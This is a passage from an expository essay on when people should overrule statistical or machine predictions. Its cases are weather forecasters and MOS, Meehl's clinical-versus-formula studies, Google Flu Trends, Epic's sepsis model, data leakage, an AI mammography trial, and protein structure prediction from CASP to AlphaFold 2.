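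Some in the Weather Service concluded that forecasters should concentrate on warnings and the first twelve hours, and pass on MOS unaltered for later periods. MacDonald, who worked at the region's headquarters in Salt Lake City, first checked how forecasters had been using MOS. He re-scored their probabilities from the winter of 1974–75 as if a rule had limited how far they could depart from it. If MOS said 80% and the forecaster said 20%, a limit of 50 points changed the forecast to 30%, a limit of 20 points changed it to 60%, and a limit of zero left the MOS figure of 80%.

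The forecasts scored best with a limit of 20 points, and substantially better than those actually issued. The formula above shows how this can happen. Suppose it rains on 60% of the days when MOS gives an 80% chance and the forecaster gives 20%. The avoidable part of the score, (p − q)², is then 0.04 for MOS and 0.16 for the forecaster. The forecaster was right to go lower, but would have scored better by keeping the MOS forecast. Lowering it only to 60% would have reduced the avoidable part to zero. MacDonald concluded that the forecasters were departing from MOS in the right direction but going too far.

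The best limit was also smaller for later periods. It was 20 to 30 points for the first twelve hours, 10 to 20 for the next twelve and 10 for the twelve after that. These limits became known as the 30-20-10 rule. MacDonald chose them after seeing the results, so the results probably overstate how well the rule would have worked on new forecasts.

The programme began on 1 December 1975. Headquarters asked forecasters to start from the MOS probability, depart from it significantly only for very good reasons, and "cozy up" to it when unsure. It also taught them where MOS was weak, for example when the physics-based model had started from a bad analysis of the current weather. Each week it ranked the nine offices by how much they had beaten MOS on forecasts for two stations each, and sent each office a list of its forecasts with their penalties. In one entry for Seattle, from 30 January 1977,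 the forecaster's probability of rain was 40% and MOS's was 60%. It rained, so the forecaster's penalty was 36 and MOS's was 16.

Over the next two seasons, forecasters had a lower average Brier score than MOS by these margins:

| Time ahead | Cool season, 1975–76 | Warm season, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 hours | 18.7% | 11.5% |
| 12–24 hours | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| 24–36 hours | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| All | 11.9% | 7.1% |

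These results are based on 12,833 cool-season forecasts and 20,229 warm-season forecasts, and every office beat MOS at every range in both seasons. In the first winter, MOS's skill relative to climatology stayed near 25% while the forecasters' rose from about 25% to nearly 34%, so the gap opened because the forecasters got better.

MacDonald then repeated the re-scoring on the new winter's forecasts. Any limit made the overall score worse, though a limit still helped slightly for the last twelve hours. The forecasters had also found situations that called for drastic departures from MOS, which the 30-20-10 rule would have forbidden. The rule seems to have described how well forecasters had used MOS in one winter, not how far a person could sensibly depart from it in general.

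### What else could explain the gain?

MacDonald credits the programme, and the timing supports this. But headquarters introduced the advice, training, rankings and weekly feedback at about the same time, so nobody can tell which worked. It also enrolled every office in the region, which left no comparison group. An unusual winter could have favoured the forecasters over the equations, although the warm season and the following winter make this less likely. By the end of January 1977 the forecasters were 8.4% ahead of MOS for that cool season, a clear lead, though smaller than the previous year's.

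The stations also differed, because the figures for earlier winters came from a national archive that included more stations for some offices. MacDonald judged the two samples comparable but showed no comparison limited to the same stations. Forecasters also knew which two stations counted toward the results and may have taken more care with them than with the rest of their area, in which case the public gained less than the table suggests.

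San Francisco ranked first in the first winter, beating MOS by 22.6%. Its forecasters could watch satellite pictures as a film loop, and the head of MacDonald's division attributed some of their success to this. But San Francisco's advantage can't account for much of the regional result, because leaving the city out of MacDonald's figures lowers the cool-season gain only from about 12% to about 11%.

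Forecasters had no need to defer more to the machine on low cloud and poor visibility, which matter to pilots. From March to December 1976, the cloud base at the test airports was in the lowest category, at or below about 100 feet, on 254 of the occasions checked. Forecasters had predicted this on 99 of them and MOS on 58. MOS had predicted the highest category, 2,000 feet or more, on 155 of them, and forecasters on 46. Yet both were "correct" on 89.6% of all ceiling forecasts, and always predicting the highest category would have scored 90.4%. Finley's tornado forecasts, ninety years earlier, would likewise have been outscored by always predicting no tornado. How much forecasters should defer therefore depended on what was being forecast, even when the same method had produced the guidance.

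### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman, who headed MacDonald's division, warned more broadly in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that a forecaster could now come to work, put the machine's output into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He called the spread of this habit "meteorological cancer". He thought incentives encouraged it, since forecasters were usually criticised when they departed from guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised when they departed from it and were right. He also thought that people could not simply step in when the weather turned dangerous, any more than an athlete could perform under pressure in a game without ever practising.

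Snellman credited computers with the great improvement in forecasts since 1958. His evidence that the decline had already begun was weak, as he partly admitted. The S1 scores of the national centre's hand-finished maps had stopped improving after 1969. This might mean that forecasters were contributing less, or only that they had got as much as they could out of a model that had improved little since 1966. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly worse for six years and then recovered. Snellman conceded that it was easy to invent explanations for such curves, and joked that his own departure from the office in 1951 could explain an earlier improvement at Chicago.

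Snellman predicted that forecasts would get significantly worse if management wrote people out of the process or stopped motivating them. Forecasts did not get worse. Meteorologists disagreed for a time about whether rain forecasts had improved much by the late 1970s, but by the mid-1980s longer records showed significant gains since the 1960s in both the local forecasts and the guidance. Some thirty years after Snellman's prediction, Stern found in *The Future Role of Humans in the Weather Forecasting Process* that the expected erosion had not happened.

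Accuracy scores alone can't show whether forecasters had grown passive, because better guidance can raise the accuracy of the final forecast even while the people issuing it contribute less and less. Stern also cites evidence that forecasters were finding the guidance ever harder to improve on, but this could happen either because they had grown passive or because the machine got better while they stayed just as good. Working forecasters' own accounts tend to support Snellman. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, by Stuart, Market and colleagues, draws on a 2004 forum of up to 200 meteorologists. It reports that reliance on model guidance was increasing, and that some forecasters said producing graphics and text could crowd out analysis of the weather.

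Judging forecasters by average scores may also reward the wrong kind of contribution. In *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, Brooks uses the errors MOS made on US temperatures in 1993 to compare two imaginary forecasters. The first knows whether MOS will be too high or too low and always shifts its forecast by one degree Fahrenheit in the right direction. The second changes the forecast only when MOS would miss by more than ten degrees, and then gives the exact temperature. The first reduces the root-mean-square error by 17.4% and the second by 11.1%, although only the second has helped anyone. MOS was within ten degrees more than 98% of the time, so the second forecaster would change about 14 of a year's 730 forecasts.

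The second round of re-scoring suggests that shading of this sort explains only part of the Western Region's gain, because cutting back the forecasters' larger departures made their scores worse. But MacDonald did not report how much of the gain came from days when it mattered whether it rained.

Stern asked instead whether forecasters still had useful information that automated forecasts lacked. For a year from August 2005, he averaged the official forecasts for Melbourne with those of an automated system he had built, and issued the results in real time. Across 2,555 forecasts for one to seven days ahead, the official forecasts accounted for 33.4% of the variation in the weather and the averages for 41.3%. The official and automated forecasts had been about equally accurate in an earlier trial, but averaging them helped because their errors differed.

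Decades after Snellman's warning, Melbourne's forecasters still had knowledge of their own to contribute, but a fixed rule combined it with the computer guidance available to them better than they did. The Western Region's forecasters had shown the same weakness in 1975, when a crude limit on how far they departed from the guidance would have improved their scores. MacDonald tried to correct it with practice and feedback, and Stern proposed that people no longer do the weighing. Brooks thought there was a significant chance that within twenty years people would only present the forecast. Forecasters are still part of the process, and they now weigh learned models as well.

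### Ensembles and reliability diagrams

A forecaster deciding whether to overrule a machine would like to know how much confidence its forecast deserves. A MOS probability helps, because it reflects how often rain followed similar model output in the past. But two days with the same model output get the same probability, even if on one of them a slight error in the starting chart would produce a very different forecast.

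No chart of the current weather is exact, so to make an ensemble forecast, a weather centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the observations. The more the runs diverge, the more sensitive the forecast is to errors in the starting state. The share of runs that produce rain can serve as a probability of rain. The US National Meteorological Center and ECMWF both began running ensembles operationally in late 1992, once computers were fast enough to run a model that many times.

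Meteorologists check probability forecasts with a reliability diagram. They group forecasts by stated probability and plot one point for each group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Points below the diagonal mean that the event happened less often than stated.

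Brier's 1950 paper already contains the numbers for such a diagram, from 85 forecasts of rain:

| Stated probability of rain | Share of occasions with rain |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

These points rise steadily when plotted, but nearly all lie well below the diagonal. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but usually overstated the chance of rain. Brier proposed adjusting the scale, so that a forecaster with this record who feels 90% sure of rain would say about 50%.

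An ensemble typically has a different fault. Its runs share one model and therefore that model's errors, so they tend to differ less from each other than from the actual weather. This makes the line on the diagram too flat, with points below the diagonal at high probabilities and above it at low ones. If an ensemble gives a 90% chance of rain on 50 days, of which 35 are wet, and a 10% chance on another 50, of which 15 are wet, its Brier score is 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% every day. Like the forecasters of 1974–75, it has gone in the right direction but too far. It has still separated days with a 70% chance of rain from days with a 30% chance, and changing its forecasts to those figures lowers the score to 0.21.

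Gneiting (2005) proposed ensemble model output statistics, which applies Glahn and Lowry's regression approach to the runs of an ensemble. The method corrects the central forecast and uses past cases to estimate how uncertain the forecast is when the runs disagree by a given amount.

These checks require many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated ensemble gives an event an 80% chance on 25 independent occasions, the event will still quite often happen as few as 17 times (68%) or as many as 23 (92%). A rain forecaster can collect hundreds of cases in a year or two. For the rare and dangerous events that Stuart and colleagues wanted verification to focus on, the record may stay too short to show whether the stated probabilities are right.

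## Accurate formulas refused and unreliable models trusted in medicine and public health, 1954–2026

Psychologists were arguing about when to overrule a formula two decades before the Western Region's rain forecasters were. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published a book comparing two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formula or table combines them, so everyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same prediction.

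The formulas were often very simple. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) describes the earliest comparison of a formula with expert judgment that they know of, a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess chose 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable for each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

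In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test scores and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude score and high school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

Meehl found about 20 studies comparing a formula with experts, and Grove and Meehl later judged that the formula did at least as well in all of them. Meehl's book prompted many more studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the difference was about as large as being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. By that standard, the formula was better in 64 studies, the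 experts were better in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. The experts had all the formula's data and more in most studies, and the formula never had more data than the experts.

Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper. On accuracy alone, formulas were clearly better about half the time and seldom worse. These results cover only tasks for which someone had managed to build a formula.

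### Why clinicians declined the formulas

Most clinicians kept using their own judgement. They can't have rejected formulas mainly for being opaque, since anyone could follow Burgess's counting, whereas a psychiatrist's reasoning couldn't be inspected.

A 1970 experiment by Lewis Goldberg suggests that the formulas did better because they were more consistent. Goldberg took the ratings of 29 clinicians who had used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Every equation predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. The equations used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights every time, and the clinicians did not. The improvement was small, but it appeared in 15 studies.

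Grove and Meehl suggest that clinicians rejected formulas because they feared for their jobs and self-image, were attached to their theories, or disliked the idea of a machine outdoing a person. They think poor scientific training mattered most, and say many practitioners had never heard of the studies comparing formulas with clinical judgment. These explanations are plausible, but Grove and Meehl offer little evidence for them. They also answer 17 objections to using formulas, and admit that a few are interesting.

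Meehl gave the best-known example of when to override a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher then learns that the professor has a broken leg and is in a hip cast. The researcher should ignore the formula. Each such fact may be too rare for a formula to include, but there are many of them, and together they could affect a fair number of patients.

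Grove and Meehl reply that if a clinician and a formula agree on 80 patients out of 100, they are equally accurate on those 80, so whichever is right more often on the other 20 is more accurate overall. Clinicians are seldom more accurate overall, so their departures from the formula can't usually be right more often than wrong.

Some kinds of departure may still be justified, as Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Suppose 5 of the 20 disagreements involve real "broken legs" and the clinician is right about all of them. The other 15 come from inconsistent weighing of ordinary facts, and the clinician is right about 4. The clinician gets 9 of the 20 right and the formula gets 11, but a clinician who overruled the formula only for the broken legs would get 16. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend overruling a formula only for very clear reasons. They knew of no study that had tested this approach.

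The rain forecasters of 1975–76 come close to such a test, and they learned to overrule their formulas in ways that improved their forecasts. They received weekly scores, which few clinicians get. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Goldberg had also given judges immediate feedback on 861 practice cases, and they still did worse than an equation with four equally weighted variables. Forecasters also had a well-supported theory of the atmosphere and instruments to measure what the theory required. Grove and Meehl argue that experts need both such a theory and such instruments if they are to improve on statistics by reasoning about causes, and that no social science has both.

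Two other objections were that a formula built at one clinic might fail at another, and that any formula goes out of date as the world changes. Grove and Meehl thought a formula would probably keep at least some of its advantage at a new clinic. They pointed out that a clinic could check how well it worked by having a clerk count its hits and misses over a few hundred cases, and that experts' habits go out of date too. In the next two cases, people relied on a predictor whose faults such a count would have exposed.

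### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports what share of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but its figures typically arrive about two weeks late. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the current figure from people's searches. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms whose popularity had most closely tracked the flu. They used the share of searches containing those terms to estimate the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness.

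With so many candidate search terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match by accident. Searches about high school basketball matched well because the season falls in winter. The engineers removed such terms by hand, but could only remove the ones that looked absurd. The first version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern, and Google revised the model that year.

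Google's revised model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. By early 2013 it was predicting more than double the CDC's figure, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). The paper compared the model with a baseline that projected older CDC reports forward and adjusted for the time of year. Google's average error was 0.486 and the baseline's was 0.311, a skill score of 1 − (0.486 / 0.311), or about −0.56. Even three-week-old CDC data estimated current flu better than Google did.

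Google and others blamed alarming news coverage, which led healthy people to search for flu. That might explain overestimates in one winter, but not for two years. Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Someone with a cold might then click through to a page on flu treatments, which would raise the model's estimate of flu. The model's errors rose and fell with searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from the flu. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because Google never published the 45 search terms the model used.

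This is distribution shift, and Google had probably caused much of it. The search data were still useful. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with the older CDC reports and corrected for Google's recent errors, the average error was 0.232, a quarter less than the baseline's. Google stopped publishing its own estimates in 2015.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that Epic Systems included in its patient-record software to score each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters using penalised logistic regression, which essentially turns a weighted sum into a probability. The model was therefore similar to the formulas Meehl had defended, but Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis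 Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that outside researchers worried that its details were proprietary.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). At the alert level they examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

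Much of the gap arose because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but considered this definition imprecise and of little use to doctors. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model that uses those orders can score well without giving them new information.

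The Michigan result came from one hospital system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later outside tests of the same model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on either Epic's figure or Michigan's to predict how well the model would work on its own patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, so it is harder to follow than a weighted sum, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at all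 four systems, even when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's alert level could get very different results. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version of the model, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

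### How test answers leak into training

Using antibiotic orders to predict sepsis is close to what machine-learning researchers call data leakage. In leakage, the data contain a clue to the answer that would not be available in real use, so the model does better on the test than in practice.

Suppose a hospital has several scans of each patient, half of the patients are ill, and a researcher sets aside 100 scans at random for the test. Sixty of these belong to patients who also have scans in the training data. A model that has learned to recognise individual patients, and nothing about the disease, can get those 60 right. It guesses on the other 40 and gets about 20 right, for a score of about 80%. On new patients it would get about 50%. The researcher could have avoided the inflated score by keeping all of each patient's scans in either the training data or the test set.

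Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews in which researchers had looked for leakage in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields, including radiology, genomics and computer security, and found leakage affecting 294 papers. This is a minimum, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The count also doesn't measure how common leakage is in science generally, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for fields where people had reported problems.

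Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction, where political scientists had reported that complex learned models were far better than logistic regression. They found leakage in every paper in their review that made this claim. In one, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together, which let information pass between the two. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

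Blind tests prevent much of this, but most researchers hold the whole dataset while they work. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that authors fill in a form arguing, step by step, that no leakage had occurred. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) later set out broader reporting standards for science that uses machine learning. Such forms depend on authors noticing their own mistakes. Peer review can miss them too. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 that gathered over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

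### The Swedish mammography trial

Even an accuracy score free of leakage does not show whether patients do better when doctors use a predictor. Doctors may ignore correct alerts, act on false ones, or already know what the model predicts. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the sepsis model, for instance, was not designed to test whether using the model saved lives.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, a learned model scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest score went to two. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

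The researchers then followed the women to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the screening. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*:

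| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The groups were almost equal in size, and AI-supported reading did not cause more false alarms. Interim results had shown that it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not show that AI reduces them. It was designed to test whether AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval fell just inside that limit. This may be the more useful finding for a health service short of radiologists.

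Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Both kinds would have counted as successes in a test on stored mammograms.

The women were randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the higher detection rate. The trial also tested radiologists and software together, so the results reflect any mistakes the radiologists made in using the software. Nobody had to explain how the model scored a mammogram. But the trial tested only one product, used by Swedish radiologists, and did not establish whether it reduced deaths from breast cancer.

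## Blind tests of protein structure prediction, 1994–2020

Protein scientists faced a version of the leakage problem by the early 1990s, and in 1994 they began running regular blind tests to deal with it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand how the protein works. In 1961, Christian Anfinsen's refolding experiment showed that the order of the amino acids determines the shape, with some important exceptions. Biologists can read a protein's sequence for a few cents, but finding its shape by experiment routinely takes months (Nielsen, 2023, *How is AI impacting science?*). A program that could predict the shape from the sequence would save a great deal of work.

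In principle, a physics-based model could predict a protein's structure by simulating how the atoms push and pull on each other until the chain settles. But the calculation is so long that it works only for small proteins of about 10 to 80 amino acids, according to Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Trying every shape wouldn't work either, because there are too many. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that a chain could never find the right shape by random search. The search would take about 10⁵² years for a chain of 100 amino acids, yet most simple proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds.

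Around 1990, protein structure prediction seemed to be advancing rapidly through simplified physical models and programs that matched new sequences to known shapes. In the 1990s, researchers at Johns Hopkins University even claimed to have largely solved the problem. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that the methods performed much worse in practical use, and that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure. This can happen without cheating, because someone who knows the right shape can keep adjusting a program until its output looks right.

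### How CASP works

John Moult of the University of Maryland and several colleagues organised the first Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, in 1994, and it has run every two years since. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures the laboratories have solved but not made public, or expect to solve soon, and publish only the sequences. Teams submit predicted structures by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental structures. The assessors see a number for each team instead of its name, so the test is blind on both sides. The participants then meet to discuss the results, which the organisers make public.

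*A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995) describes how hard it was to set up a blind test. The organisers learned of 33 suitable proteins, but laboratories did not solve some of the structures in time and published others too early. 35 teams made predictions for 24 proteins. Nearly all the leading groups took part, except in the hardest category, where teams had to predict a shape without relying on known structures. Four people whom the organisers considered key in that field either declined or did not submit predictions. Moult and colleagues left readers to decide what this meant, but noted that taking part required courage because the results would be public.

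"Plenty went wrong with these predictions," they wrote, and they considered these failures the main value of the exercise. The only reliable method was to find a related protein of known structure, called a template, and copy its shape. Modellers then tried to adjust the copy to fit the new sequence, but found it hard to get closer to the real structure than the template was. The unaltered template was a baseline much like persistence in weather forecasting, and many early methods could not beat it. Energy calculations based on physics seemed only to make the errors worse. When there was no template, the predictions were essentially random.

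### GDT_TS

Since the third round, the assessors' main score has been GDT_TS, the global distance test total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far apart they put each amino acid's central carbon atom. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 Å of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on.

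Suppose a piece of protein has five amino acids, and a prediction misplaces them by 0.5, 0.9, 1.6, 3.0 and 12 Å. Two of the five are within 1 Å, three within 2 Å, and four within both 4 Å and 8 Å, so the GDT_TS is (40 + 60 + 80 + 80) / 4, or 65. The root-mean-square error is 5.6 Å, nearly all of it from the last amino acid. If the last one were off by 30 Å, the root-mean-square error would rise to 13.5 Å, but GDT_TS would still be 65. Under GDT_TS, teams therefore get credit for the parts of a structure they predicted correctly, which was useful when most predictions were poor.

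Lupas and colleagues say that a score of about 20 means the model is largely random, and about 50 means the overall fold is right. Above 80, more and more of the details are correct. They consider a model that scores above 95 as good as an experimental one. The organisers of the 2020 round set that threshold at about 90, because experimental structures also contain errors and because even the best models of easy targets had levelled off near that score in earlier rounds.

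### From co-evolution to AlphaFold

Progress was slow for two decades. In 1997 the *New York Times* headlined its report on the second round "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Better search programs then found more distantly related proteins to use as templates, but scores hardly improved between about 2002 and 2016.

The next advance came from comparing related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may disrupt the fit between them unless the other changes too. Positions that tend to change together across many species are therefore probably close together in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. A list of such contacts greatly narrows the range of shapes the protein could have.

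In 1994, biologists proposed predicting which parts of a protein touch by finding those that change together during evolution, but for years this worked badly. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. Methods that analysed one pair at a time could not separate such pairs from real contacts. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that from 2000 to 2014, only about 20% of the long-range contacts that programs predicted with most confidence were right. Statistical methods that considered all pairs at once raised this to just under 50% in 2016, and neural networks raised it to around 70% in 2018.

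DeepMind first took part that year, with AlphaFold. It used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids, then adjusted a model of the chain to fit those distances. Its median GDT_TS was 58.9 on the hardest targets, those with no detectable relative of known structure. The best median in 2016 had been about 40. But AlphaFold gave the best model for only about a third of the targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues say it built directly on ideas from other CASP teams.

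In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 on all targets. Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021), who assessed the 38 hardest and borderline targets, reported in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* that its first-choice models scored 84.6 on average. The best first-choice models from all the other teams, picked separately for each target, averaged 66.5. On one coronavirus protein, ORF8, AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 and the runner-up 42.9.

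The assessors rank teams by Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a team is above the average. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold's total on the hard and borderline targets of 2018 was 68.3, and the second team's was 48.2. In 2020 the average Z-score on such targets was 2.51 for AlphaFold 2 and 1.02 for the next team. The rest of the field had also improved, and publicly available servers were by then about as good as the AlphaFold of 2018.

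DeepMind's own paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. This measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. Bouatta and colleagues give a median backbone error of about 1.6 Å, which is still very accurate.

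Whether such predictions are as good as experiments depends partly on the score required. About two thirds of the targets had a model that scored above 90, the organisers' threshold. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, so fewer than half of its models can have scored above 95.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, which comes to describe how the two are placed relative to each other. It can also use templates, but often does well without them.

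The two tables then pass through 48 network blocks, each using one table to update the other. Much of this relies on attention, a technique from machine translation. For any two positions, the network calculates a weight that sets how much information passes between them, and it learns from the training data how to calculate these weights. Earlier programs mostly used networks designed for images. These networks combine information from neighbouring points, which suits proteins less well because amino acids at opposite ends of a chain may touch.

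The designers also built in some geometry. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 therefore updates its description of each pair using triangles that include that pair. This pushes the table towards physically possible distances, but does not force them to obey the rule at every step.

The last part of the network converts the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and turns them. The pieces can separate temporarily, so the network can correct one part of the protein without moving everything attached to it. The whole network then runs again on its own output, for four passes in all. It also estimates how accurate each part of the structure is.

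DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures determined by laboratories since the 1970s. Training compared the predicted positions of atoms with the real ones and adjusted some 93 million numbers in the network to reduce the error. DeepMind then had the network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the network's most confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the archive. Almost every part of the system trained together, so each part learned whatever improved the final structure. The 2018 network had learned only to predict distances, which could contradict one another.

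The designers can say what each part of the network is for. Jumper and colleagues removed parts and retrained the network, and found that many different features contributed to its accuracy. To see how a structure takes shape, they trained extra modules to output the predicted structure after every block, which gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein. The network found the right shape for one bacterial protein within the first few blocks, but for ORF8 it kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end.

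None of this shows what rule the network uses to get from a sequence to a shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that it must have learned something general, since there are vastly more possible arrangements of atoms than the archive contains. But they doubt that it learned the forces between atoms as physicists understand them. Some proteins in the test bind a zinc ion or a haem group, the iron-containing molecule that makes blood red. AlphaFold 2 accurately placed the parts of the protein around them, even though its calculation included neither. A physical explanation would have to include the ion, but Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold 2 produces the structure most likely to appear in the archive, and that the presence of an ion can sometimes be predicted from the sequence.

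Physics also contributed less to the accuracy than experts had expected. In 2008 the CASP organisers added a category for refining rough models, assuming that the last step to atomic accuracy would require physical calculations. AlphaFold 2 does end with a physical calculation that corrects impossible bonds, but this doesn't make its structures more accurate by the usual scores.

Nielsen describes a later test of whether the network had memorised the kinds of shapes in the archive. The test used OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2. Its developers removed 95% of the broad classes of protein shape from the training data and trained it again from scratch. It lost a good deal of accuracy but still did about as well as the AlphaFold of 2018, so it did much more than recall familiar shapes.

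### The checks that convinced the assessors

In August 2020 the assessors met online to discuss surprisingly accurate predictions from group 427. They did not yet know this was DeepMind. One of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the folding problem or "they cheated somehow".

Another assessor, Andrei Lupas, had a way to find out. His laboratory had been trying for almost a decade to solve the structure of a receptor from a microbe's cell membrane. They had X-ray data from crystals of the receptor, but a detector records only the brightness of the scattered X-rays. Reconstructing the structure also requires their phases, meaning how the peaks and troughs of the waves line up. Crystallographers often estimate the phases from a similar structure, a method called molecular replacement. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, this typically works well only if the similar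 structure is within about 1.5 Å of the real one.

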